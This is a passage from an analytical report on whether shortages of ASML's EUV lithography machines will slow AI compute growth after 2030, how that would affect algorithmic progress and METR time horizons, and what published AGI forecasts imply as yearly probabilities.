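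After that, AI chip output could grow only through more machines and better chips. Adding 100 machines a year to 700 is 14% growth. If the chips were also 30% better, yearly output, measured in computing power, would grow about 1.5x. The most ambitious version of ASML's plan gives about 1.6x. In orders of magnitude, that is around half the recent rate.

For computing power to keep growing 2.5x a year, the number of lithography machines in chip factories would have to grow about 92% a year. ASML would have to make roughly 650 in 2031, more than six times as many as Dylan Patel expects it to make in 2030. Even if ASML raised production 30% every year, the number of machines could not grow faster than 30% a year for long, so computing power would eventually grow about 1.7x a year.

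This is the strongest support for premise 2, that companies can't keep up the present growth in compute much beyond 2030. The estimated ceiling could be wrong by a factor of two without changing the conclusion much. If the ceiling were 400 GW instead of 200 GW, AI would have room for about one more year of growth at 1.9x and would then slow by just as much.

### Could the industry get around the limit?

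Higher prices are the usual remedy for a shortage. ASML charges $300–400 million for an EUV machine. Making the chips for a gigawatt of data centre each year takes 3.5 machines, which cost about $1.2 billion and last for many years, while the data centre itself costs roughly $50 billion. AI companies could easily pay double for the machines. According to Dylan Patel, ASML has never raised prices by more than its machines improved. That may be changing. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) describes planned price increases despite resistance from TSMC.

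At first, higher prices would mainly move machines from making phone chips to making AI chips. To make more machines, ASML needs more from its suppliers, and that takes years. Each machine has about 18 extremely precise mirrors, most of them from the German company Zeiss, which probably employs fewer than 1,000 people on this work. More than 10,000 companies contribute parts, counting suppliers' suppliers. Dylan Patel thought in March that these firms also didn't believe demand would grow so much. ASML's recent plans suggest that this is changing. According to Hsiao, ASML can add 30% in both 2027 and 2028 without new cleanrooms, and it began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September 2026. The campus might raise production around 2030, but extra machines change the total slowly, as the table shows.

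Faster machines would help sooner, because companies can upgrade the ones they already own. Dylan Patel left such improvements out of his calculation to keep it simple, although he said ASML was working on doubling the power of its light source. If the average machine exposed 100 wafers an hour instead of 75, the ceiling would rise from 200 GW to about 275. ASML is expanding the upgrades it offers, and demand for them is strong, according to StatementDog's transcript. Newer chips and memory need more exposures, which will use up part of the gain.

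A new kind of memory could reduce the number of exposures needed per gigawatt. Manufacturers hope to start stacking DRAM cells around the end of the decade, which would let each exposure produce far more memory. If that halved the exposures for memory, the total for a gigawatt would fall from 2 million to about 1.6 million, and the same 700 machines could support about 260 GW. Factories would need extensive refitting first, so this is more likely to help in the early 2030s than earlier.

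Faster machines and better memory together might raise the ceiling by about 70%. At recent growth rates, AI would use up that extra capacity in under a year. Such improvements would have to continue every year, on top of the usual gains in chips, to change what happens after 2030.

Older processes don't need EUV machines. Dwarkesh Patel suggested making AI chips on the 7-nanometre process, which Nvidia used for the A100 in 2020. He pointed out that Nvidia's recent chips are only about three times as fast as the A100 at the same precision, and that part of that gain comes from better design. He thought 7-nanometre factories might supply another 50 or 100 GW of chips.

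Dylan Patel replied that the real difference is much larger, because large models run across many chips and lose time whenever data passes between them. He said that on two Chinese models, Nvidia's Blackwell chips have about 20 times the performance of its older Hopper chips at a typical response speed. But he acknowledged that Nvidia makes both on the same process, so the gap comes from better design and networking. Engineers could bring some of those improvements to a new 7-nanometre chip, and Patel accepted that companies might become desperate enough to make such chips. They would use more electricity for the same work, which would make power harder to find just as AI needed hundreds of gigawatts.

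Factories could build more of these older chips because they are made with longer-wavelength ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are simpler and more plentiful. ASML can make about 130 of its advanced DUV machines in 2026 and plans the same 30% increase for 2027. Older processes are therefore a second source of supply, and probably the most important reason to think growth could stay somewhat above 1.5x for a few years after AI chips use all the EUV capacity.

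China could provide another. Its 7-nanometre factories still depend on ASML's DUV machines, but Dylan Patel is confident that China will make its own by 2030, perhaps about 100 a year, a number he calls "a shot in the dark". He also expects China to have working EUV machines by then, though not in large numbers. ASML took five to seven years to go from working machines to mass production. If China took as long, it would mass-produce EUV machines starting between 2035 and 2037. That would be too late to extend the scaling window, but it could speed up growth in compute again if AGI had still not arrived.

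## Whether better algorithms can make up for slower growth in compute

A shortage of EUV machines could slow growth in compute to about 1.5x a year around 2030, but researchers would still be finding better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving 3x a year, effective compute would grow 4.5x a year, instead of the 12x it would grow if compute were still growing 4x. Measured in orders of magnitude per year, growth would be 40% slower. On Epoch AI's higher estimates, with training compute growing 5x a year and algorithms improving 10x, it would be only 31% slower.

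The yearly chance of AGI would drop by two-thirds or more only if algorithmic progress slowed along with growth in compute. Proponents of the scaling-window argument expect algorithmic progress to slow because researchers need compute to test their ideas and AI companies can't keep multiplying the number of researchers.

### What researchers need to find better methods

Anthropic, a leading developer, spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Even if Anthropic stopped serving customers, it could raise its research compute by two-thirds at most. After that, research compute could grow only as fast as its total compute.

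Companies use a small part of this research compute to train the models they release. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume this part is about a tenth, based on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Nearly all the rest goes to experiments.

The number of researchers has grown more slowly than compute. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6x a year, or about tenfold every five years. The company could probably keep that up for a while by hiring from the rest of the technology industry, but a second tenfold increase would be much harder. Whitfill and colleagues add that the same investment pays for both chips and staff, so growth in the two may well slow together. That would change if AI could do the researchers' work.

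Forecasters often use a formula to estimate how the pace of software progress depends on labour and compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which the pace is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.5x as fast, and doubling compute alone makes it about 1.4x as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the two inputs equal weight, so researchers would have to work nine times as fast to triple the pace of progress on the same compute. These weights are rough assumptions, but any formula of this kind implies that progress slows when one input becomes scarce, and that more of the other can partly make up for it.

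### A model in which progress follows compute

Whitfill and colleagues worked out how slower growth in compute would affect AI's time horizon, which is METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR pays professionals to attempt software tasks, times them, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5, that was about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

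The model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms, so A · C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much discovery speeds up with more experiments, and β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find as methods improve.

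Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise this rate, while past progress lowers it. If experimental compute grows steadily, the two effects eventually balance, and A^β then grows exactly as fast as E^λ. This gives:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Growth rates here are logarithmic, measured for example in orders of magnitude a year. The paper cites an earlier estimate that λ/β is about 0.95 for OpenAI. With that value, algorithms improve 3.7x a year when experimental compute grows 4x a year, but only about 1.5x when it grows 1.5x. The familiar 3x a year would then result from rapid growth in compute, and developers could not count on it once that growth slows.

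Whitfill and colleagues then note that from 2019 to 2025, AI's time horizon doubled about every seven months and OpenAI's research compute also grew exponentially. Given the two equations, both trends can hold only if each 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by a fixed percentage. They also assume that training and experiments keep the same shares of research compute. The time horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of research compute, so if one halves, the other does too.

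The second equation leaves out researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not labour, limits algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity. If AI researchers could speed up progress on a fixed amount of compute, the proportional rule would no longer hold. In an appendix, they add human labour to the equation and give it about two-thirds of the weight. If staff numbers keep growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

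The table applies these versions to a larger slowdown, in which compute growth falls from 4x to 1.5x a year. The scaling-window argument has to rule out the case in the first row. All the figures are for the long run, since algorithmic progress would take time to settle at the slower pace.

| What algorithmic progress depends on | Algorithmic gain a year, before | Algorithmic gain a year, after | Effective compute growth, after | Pace compared with before |
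|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither compute nor staff | 3x | 3x | 4.5x | 61% |
| Compute and staff; staff keep growing 1.6x | 2.1x | 1.5x | 2.3x | 39% |
| Compute only | 3.7x | 1.5x | 2.2x | 29% |
| Compute and staff; staff stop growing | 2.1x | 1.1x | 1.7x | 25% |

The values in the last three rows are fairly close, so the relative weight of compute and labour matters little for this argument, and much less than whether algorithmic progress depends on these inputs at all.

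The record from 2019 to 2025 can't establish whether better algorithms can make up for slower growth in compute, because when everything grows at a constant rate, we can't tell which input is responsible for progress. If algorithms had improved 3x a year regardless of compute, the time horizon and compute would both still have grown steadily, as they did, but halving compute growth after 2025 would slow progress by only 28%.

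### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested another of the model's claims, that the time horizon rises by a fixed percentage for each 1% of extra compute. They used two families of openly available language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family come in several sizes but share nearly the same training methods, so differences within a family should come mostly from compute.

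They plotted 30 data points on logarithmic scales and fitted lines with the same slope but a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). They estimate that ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The points levelled off somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, so the balance between model size and data changed as the models grew. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by calculating the least compute that could have achieved the same training result, the R² rose to 0.949.

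This is reasonable support for the first equation over about four orders of magnitude of compute. But it comes from only two model families, and the researchers estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. Only Llama was measured directly on METR's tasks, and less carefully than usual. A curve that flattened slightly fitted better, with an R² of 0.972. The scaling-window argument depends more on the second equation, which says that algorithmic progress follows experimental compute. The test provides no evidence for that equation because it holds algorithms fixed.

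### How long a slowdown could delay longer tasks

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecasts on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving as before and that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

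If the seven-month trend continued, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2029, but in the slowdown forecast it does so in 2033. At 80% reliability, the forecast reaches the one-month milestone seven years later than the trend would. The delay is longer because models reach 80% reliability later than 50%, so they have more progress left to make when compute growth slows.

If returns to compute diminish, as the slight flattening in the Llama and Qwen data suggests, the delays grow, and a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability comes seven years late instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative. Its starting trend is out of date, because AI's time horizon has since grown much faster than in their data.

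### Gains that appear only at large scale

Aside from the need for experiments, algorithmic progress could also depend on compute because some methods help much more in large models than in small ones. For instance, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found in small experiments that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with compute.

The same researchers removed later improvements from a small transformer, first one at a time and then together. These included changes to how the network adjusts its weights and tracks word order. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain each. Together they gave less than a tenfold gain, which was smaller than the product of their separate gains. Earlier work by Epoch AI researchers and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023, and small improvements could not account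 for much of it.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gain to two changes that help more at larger scale: the transformer and a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. At the scale of notable models in 2023, the researchers estimate gains of 352x from the transformer and 3.7x from the correction. The other changes they studied bring the total to about 3,360x. Measured in orders of magnitude, the two changes account for 88% of that total.

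It is risky to assume that algorithms will still improve 3x a year after compute slows, because some of the measured improvement depends on growth in compute. Measured against an LSTM, the efficiency of a modern type of transformer seems to improve 63% a year simply because developers keep training larger ones, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold. The 63% assumes that compute grows 4.1x a year, roughly its historical rate. If compute grew 1.5x a year, the same relationship would give an improvement of only about 15% a year.

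Slower growth in compute could also delay the discovery of better algorithms. A method that helps a lot at large scale may show little benefit in a small trial, so researchers can miss it unless they have enough compute for larger trials. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore argues that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

The evidence for this comes from small models, with at most 29 million parameters. The researchers extrapolated by roughly five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of 2023 models, and a small error in the LSTM's measured slope would change the 352x considerably. Their overall estimate is also smaller than the earlier 22,000x by a factor of 6.5. Better training data might explain part of that gap, but they didn't test different datasets. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author argued in September 2026 that progress in pretraining comes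 mostly from data. If so, more of the progress might continue after growth in compute slows, although developers also use compute to filter and write training data.

Some forecasters who rely on effective compute accept that it ignores how an innovation's savings can vary with scale. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues, gives the example of an innovation that reduces the compute needed twofold for a tiny model and tenfold for an enormous one. It keeps effective compute as a useful simplification, partly because leading AI companies plan with it. It also notes that new methods may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they extend what AI can do. The usual estimates of algorithmic progress track the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so they could overstate how far better algorithms alone would advance the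 most capable models after 2030.

The Llama and Qwen results fit fairly well with the idea that the small algorithmic improvements since 2017 made models more efficient by about the same factor at every size. Both families are transformers, and their abilities rose with compute at similar rates.

### Progress sped up more than compute did

If the time horizon always grew in proportion to compute, faster growth in one should come with faster growth in the other. METR's recent measurements allow a rough check. The original doubling time of seven months equals growth of 3.3x a year. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, or about 7x a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November it was about 3.6 months, or 10x a year.

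On a log scale, 10x a year is nearly twice the original rate. If algorithmic progress were proportional to compute growth, compute growth would also have had to nearly double on that scale, from 4x a year to about 15x.

None of the spending or chip figures comes close to that. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) puts growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. If computing power per dollar also improved by 30–40% a year, Anthropic's compute grew about 5x a year and OpenAI's about 4x. Worldwide computing capacity grew 2.6x in the latest year covered by Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

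Anthropic's compute spending did speed up in 2026, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first two quarters combined. These figures come from separate analyses that may count costs differently, but the increase is too large for that to explain all of it. However, the time horizon had already started growing faster before 2026, so the extra spending can't have caused most of that change.

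Developers may have gained more useful compute than chip capacity suggests. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, because software and chips became better suited to the work. Reinforcement learning depends heavily on running models, so compute for that kind of training and research may have grown faster than the number of chips, though even 4.6x growth is far below 15x.

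### Could the time horizon be misleading?

Part of the change may come from the tasks METR uses. When it enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The older tasks also became too easy for the best models, and METR warns that results above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable. Its November estimate uses new, harder tasks.

The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always mean the same increase in ability, either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth after 2023 could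 have come from models moving through this easier range. But the best models had passed it by early 2025, with time horizons of about 50 minutes, so it can't explain the faster growth since then.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined a different weakness, uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, and one kind of error moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested, it would underestimate how long those tasks take, which could also change the doubling time.

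These problems make the 3.6-month figure less precise than it sounds, but they would probably have to be much larger to bring it back to seven months. Growth on recent software tasks has therefore not been strictly proportional to compute, and something else must have added to it.

Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance explains 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4x when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*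 (2026).

Tadepalli objects that training compute is the wrong thing to look at. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would also have had a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI assistance explains less than half of the acceleration. The rise in Anthropic's spending makes this plausible, but the argument rests partly on the company's incentives. If Tadepalli is right, progress at Anthropic still depends heavily on compute, and a chip shortage would slow it even with very productive AI researchers.

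### Reinforcement learning as a one-time gain

Developers could also have sped up progress by moving compute to a better use. Suppose reinforcement learning's share of training compute rose from 1% to 50% in two years, while the total grew 4x a year. Compute for reinforcement learning would grow 800-fold over the two years, or about 28x a year. Pretraining compute would still grow eightfold, so developers would lose little by making the change.

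Once reinforcement learning has half of the compute, its share can at most double, so the compute it uses can soon grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, made this argument when it estimated that the time horizon was growing 10x a year. It forecast that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of compute spending.

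That condition now seems to hold, since 80,000 Hours says reinforcement learning already takes most training compute. Yet METR's November estimate was still equivalent to 10x a year, which is some evidence that the one-time shift isn't the only cause. A slowdown could still appear in 2027, because released models lag behind changes in how developers train new ones.

The timing of earlier gains also raises doubts. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that there had seemed to be a reasonable case that much more reinforcement learning would raise the time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt found that progress that year was about 50% faster than the historical rate, but with no very large jumps despite big increases in reinforcement learning.

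The pattern across subjects fits the explanation better. Epoch AI found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply because computers can check answers automatically. Progress did not clearly speed up on a machine-learning benchmark that gave models no outside tools, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Faster growth in METR's time horizon may therefore overstate how much progress towards AGI has sped up, since AGI also requires work whose quality is hard to check.

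Reinforcement learning probably caused much of the acceleration in 2024 and 2025, with AI assistance becoming more important in 2026. METR's account of Anthropic fits that order, since METR thinks causes other than AI assistance mattered more in late 2025. To the extent that the gain came from reinforcement learning, growth should slow once developers have finished moving compute to it, possibly before chips run short. A chip shortage would then slow growth again. The gain from AI assistance could continue for longer, but only if AI keeps adding research labour faster than companies could by hiring people.

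Models may be able to do month-long tasks before either slowdown takes effect. In its November post, METR estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on its new tasks. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours by about September 2027. Even if growth returned immediately to one doubling every seven months, it would get there around May 2028. Both dates are years before 2033, the date in Whitfill and colleagues' slowdown forecast, and before EUV machines are likely to limit growth in compute. The time horizon would reach a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in late 2028 at the faster rate but not until mid-2030 at the slower one, by which time a shortage of chips could delay it further.

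## What the published numbers imply year by year

If growth in compute falls to about 1.5x a year and algorithmic progress slows with it, the yearly chance of AGI should fall by about two-thirds, unless each further order of magnitude has become more likely to be enough for AGI. Few people who make the scaling-window argument have published yearly chances, but several have given probabilities for longer periods, which simple arithmetic can convert into yearly ones.

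### Nesov's calculation from costs

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* projects the slowdown, starting from the 160-fold growth of OpenAI's largest training systems in four years, or 3.55x a year. To see how much of this growth came from spending, Nesov compared two systems built two years apart. A cluster of 100,000 H100s cost about $4–5 billion in 2024, including the buildings and networking. The Abilene site would have 11 times that cluster's computing power in 2026. Abilene's chips come in racks of 72, at about $4 million a rack, so 400,000 to 500,000 chips would cost $22–28 billion.

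The cost of the largest system therefore rose about 2.35x a year, and computing power per dollar rose 1.42x a year, close to Epoch AI's long-run estimate of 1.39x. From there the projection takes four steps:

1. If costs keep rising 2.35x a year, the largest system costs about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the first was just about plausible and the second impossible unless AI had become much more capable.
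2. Between 2022 and 2028, growth of 3.55x a year multiplies computing power by 3.55⁶, or about 2,000.
3. Once spending stops rising, computing power grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, at 1.4x a year.
4. At that rate, another 2,000-fold increase takes log 2,000 / log 1.4, or about 22 years, which is until 2050.

Growth in compute drops from 0.55 orders of magnitude a year to 0.15. If every order of magnitude had the same chance of producing AGI, the yearly chance would fall by almost three-quarters.

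Nesov also expected the second 2,000-fold increase to achieve less than the first, because text would run out. He considered a very sparse model, which uses only a small part of its network for each word. Training it on the 2028 system would ideally use about 1,400 trillion tokens. Developers might have to train it on the same 100 trillion tokens 14 times, but text loses much of its value after about five repetitions.

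### What has changed since 2025

The spending limit has held up worst. Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, so a $140 billion system in 2028 now looks plausible. Even a $770 billion system is conceivable. If worldwide AI investment grew 1.7x a year from its 2026 level of $1 trillion, it would reach about $8.4 trillion in 2030, and the system would cost 9% of that. If investment levelled off near $1.2 trillion, the system would cost almost two-thirds of it. Nesov's exception for great commercial success may also apply by 2030, and his worry about text matters less now that most training compute goes to reinforcement learning.

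The rate of 1.4x a year after the slowdown is still reasonable, but it could be too high or too low. A commenter on Nesov's post preferred to count chips instead of dollars, and expected wafer production to grow 1.3x a year and chips to improve 1.2x a year. At the combined rate of 1.56x a year, the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22.

Another commenter pointed out that chip companies now earn very high profits, and that without those profits a data centre might cost 30–60% less. Nesov put the possible saving at 60% at most, and calculated that even this would shorten the 22 years by less than three. He added that if prices fell before 2030, scaling would be faster before the slowdown, making the contrast with the years after it sharper.

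Nesov became more pessimistic about chips in 2026. In the comments on *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, he argued that transistors have almost stopped shrinking, while each new manufacturing process needs more EUV exposures per wafer. The computing power of the chips made each year might then grow little faster than the number of EUV machines. Based on the estimates in the section on chips, that would mean growth of 14–22% a year around 2031, rather than 50%. Chips have recently improved faster than this argument implies, but this is partly because designers switched to lower-precision numbers, which they can't keep doing for long.

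Nesov's calculation of the size of the drop has held up better than his explanation for it. Growth of between 1.2x and 1.6x a year after the slowdown still looks likely, whether or not investors lose interest.

### Todd's three scenarios

To convert a forecast, take the probability that AGI has not arrived by the start of a period, S₀, and by its end, S₁. If the period lasts n years, then:

yearly chance = 1 − (S₁ / S₀)^(1/n)

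This is the constant yearly chance that would produce the forecast. It can't show changes within the period.

In the October 2026 version of his article for 80,000 Hours, Todd very roughly gives 40% to a fast scenario, 30% to a medium one that plays out before 2036, and 30% to everything else. He assumes no major pause in AI development. Suppose "fast" means by the end of 2029, about 3.2 years after he wrote. The probability of no AGI then falls from 100% to 60% by the end of 2029, and from 60% to 30% by the end of 2035:

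- Late 2026 to 2029: 1 − 0.60^(1/3.2) = 15% a year
- 2030 to 2035: 1 − (0.30 / 0.60)^(1/6) = 11% a year

The yearly chance of AGI falls from 15% to 11%, a drop of a little more than a quarter. At 15% a year, it takes 4.3 years to reach an even chance of AGI, and at 11% it takes six. That is a modest change given the claim that the yearly probability "decreases substantially". If the yearly chance fell by two-thirds, to about 5%, the probability of the medium scenario would be only about 16% instead of 30%.

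The result depends heavily on when the fast scenario ends, which Todd doesn't define exactly. If it ends at the start of 2029, the yearly chance falls from 21% to 9%. If it runs to the end of 2030, a year later than assumed above, the yearly chance rises from 11.5% to 13%.

Todd also warns that his probabilities can easily move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next. If he moved 25 points out of the fast scenario and split them equally between the other two, the yearly chance would rise from 5% before 2030 to 11% afterwards, the opposite of what the scaling-window argument predicts. If he moved 25 points the other way, the yearly chance would fall from 28% before 2030 to 11% afterwards. The later figure is 11% in both cases because he always gives half of the remaining probability to the years before 2036.

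Past forecasting errors give some reason to lean towards the second version. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his forecasts from March 2025 and found that progress had been faster than he expected. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI even more. If forecasters are still making the same error, the fast scenario deserves more than 40%, and the fall after 2030 is steeper than his numbers imply.

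His fast scenario requires AI with transformative effects, while his medium one requires only an automated coder, with AGI possibly following years later. Some of the 30% must therefore cover futures in which AGI arrives after 2035, so the yearly chance of AGI in 2030–2035 would be somewhat below 11%.

In a footnote, Todd writes that AGI is probably less likely to arrive in the 2030s than in the next five years, and less likely still in the 2040s. A constant yearly chance would give the same order, so this doesn't necessarily mean the yearly chance falls. At a constant 11% a year, AGI has a 44% chance of arriving in the first five years, 38% in the following decade and 12% in the decade after that. Later periods get less because AGI is more likely to have arrived before they begin.

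### Nesov's probabilities

In 2025, Nesov put 10% on AGI by the end of 2027, 30% on AGI by about 2030, another 50% on 2030–2045 and the last 20% on later years. These figures imply an average yearly chance of AGI, if it hasn't already arrived, of just under 8% before 2030 and 8% from 2030 to 2044, so the average doesn't fall after 2030. This calculation starts in the middle of 2025 and takes "by about 2030" to mean the end of 2029.

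Nesov's average yearly chance of AGI before 2030 combines about 4% a year through 2027 with 12% a year in 2028 and 2029, because he expected models trained on much larger systems to arrive only towards the end of the decade. The later 8% a year is a third lower than the 12%.

He said AGI was more likely early in the 2030s than late. If developers still hadn't built it by the early 2030s, after extra time with that much compute, he would think it less likely that such compute was enough. His yearly chance therefore starts above the 8% average and later falls below it. It can't start far above 8%, because a constant 8% already gives his median of about 2034.

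The drop from 12% to an average of 8% is surprisingly gentle for someone whose own calculation has compute growing about a quarter as fast. Part of the explanation is that he allowed for a thousandfold increase in compute between 2030 and 2045, which requires 1.58x a year, not 1.4x. The rest comes from how likely he thought each order of magnitude was to be enough:

| | 2028–2029 | 2030–2044 |
|---|---|---|
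| Growth in training compute | 1 order of magnitude in 2 years | 3 orders of magnitude in 15 years |
| Chance of AGI per order of magnitude, if not yet reached | 22% | 34% |
| Yearly chance | 12% | 8% |

The slowdown alone would have cut the yearly chance from 12% to 5%, but Nesov also assumed a higher chance per order of magnitude, which brought it back up to 8%. His reason for the higher chance was that developers would have more time for the tedious practical work of making systems useful. He thought some progress depends on time rather than compute.

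He later moved closer to the scaling-window argument. In a revised forecast, he gave 10% to 2026 and 2027 together and then 10% a year until 2032. He put the yearly chance "notably lower" from 2032 to 2038, and lower still after that, but gave no figure for the lower rate. If each 10% is the chance that AGI arrives in that period given that it hasn't arrived before, the total reaches 47% by the end of 2032, which fits his median of 2032–2033. The yearly chance declines later partly because he thinks a lasting ban becomes more likely the longer AGI takes.

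Nesov's 2026 forecast gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032, or about 11% a year from the beginning of 2027 to the end of 2032. Takeoff here means the start of very rapid self-improvement, which comes later than AGI. He also argues that industry run by robots would make superintelligence feasible by about 2050 at the latest, barring a ban or some other disruption. If the other 50% were spread evenly over 2033 to 2050, the yearly chance would drop to 5.6% in 2033 and climb back above 10% by the early 2040s, so the dip would last about a decade. The even spread is only an illustration, but the yearly chance has to rise again in any forecast with a firm end date.

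### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model includes slower growth in compute and hiring. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists chip production, investment, recruitment and energy as likely limits. The model also includes AI's contribution to research, which speeds up progress.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each published a forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* for when an automated coder will arrive, which they define as AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This is a much lower bar than AGI, so their dates aren't comparable with Todd's or Nesov's, but the shape of the forecasts is still informative. All three assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

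| Forecaster | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's numbers imply that from 2027 until April 2030, AGI has about a 50% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already. He leaves only 10% for all later years.

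Lifland's yearly chance averages 20% between June 2027 and January 2030, and 4% between then and 2070. Because the second figure is an average over 40 years, it doesn't show how quickly the chance falls after January 2030. For example, his yearly chance could be 12% in 2031 and 2% in 2060 and still average 4% over the period.

Halstead gave two more points, which make his forecast the most useful of the three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that he gives 60% to an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. With his 90% by 2050, the yearly chance is:

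- August 2026 to the end of 2029: 1 − 0.40^(1/3.4) = 24%
- 2030 to 2034: 1 − (0.20 / 0.40)^(1/5) = 13%
- 2035 to 2049: 1 − (0.10 / 0.20)^(1/15) = 4.5%

This is a much clearer decline than Todd's. The yearly chance nearly halves after 2029 and then falls by about another two-thirds after 2034.

Slower growth in compute explains only part of the fall in the yearly chance. Before Halstead adjusted the results, his version of the model gave 70% by 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035, or about 30% a year until 2030 and 20% a year after that. He thought this was too confident and lowered both probabilities, mainly to allow for problems the model leaves out. His adjustment increased the fall in the yearly chance from a third to almost half. If an automated coder hasn't arrived by 2030, it becomes more likely that the model was wrong about how hard the task is, so the yearly chance would fall even if compute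 kept growing at its present rate.

The change from Lifland's earlier forecast supports this reading. In December 2025, his 10%, 50% and 90% dates were mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085, which imply a yearly chance of 11% up to the median and 3% after it. By August, the chance before the median had nearly doubled to 20%, while the chance after it had risen only to 4%. Faster progress made Lifland expect success sooner, but it hardly changed his forecast for the case where the present approach fails.

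These forecasts have been changing quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August, his median was November 2027. The group moved its forecasts earlier again in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such AI would meet or slightly exceed this report's definition of AGI. This forecast would imply a yearly chance of 31–60%, at least twice Todd's, and would leave much less probability for the 2030s.

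Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's evidence is about automating AI research and can't show that AI will soon master everything else. If AI has to gather data slowly in other fields, AGI could arrive years after a superhuman AI researcher. The yearly chance of an automated coder arriving could then fall sharply after 2030 while the yearly chance of AGI was still rising.

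### Why the yearly chance falls so gently

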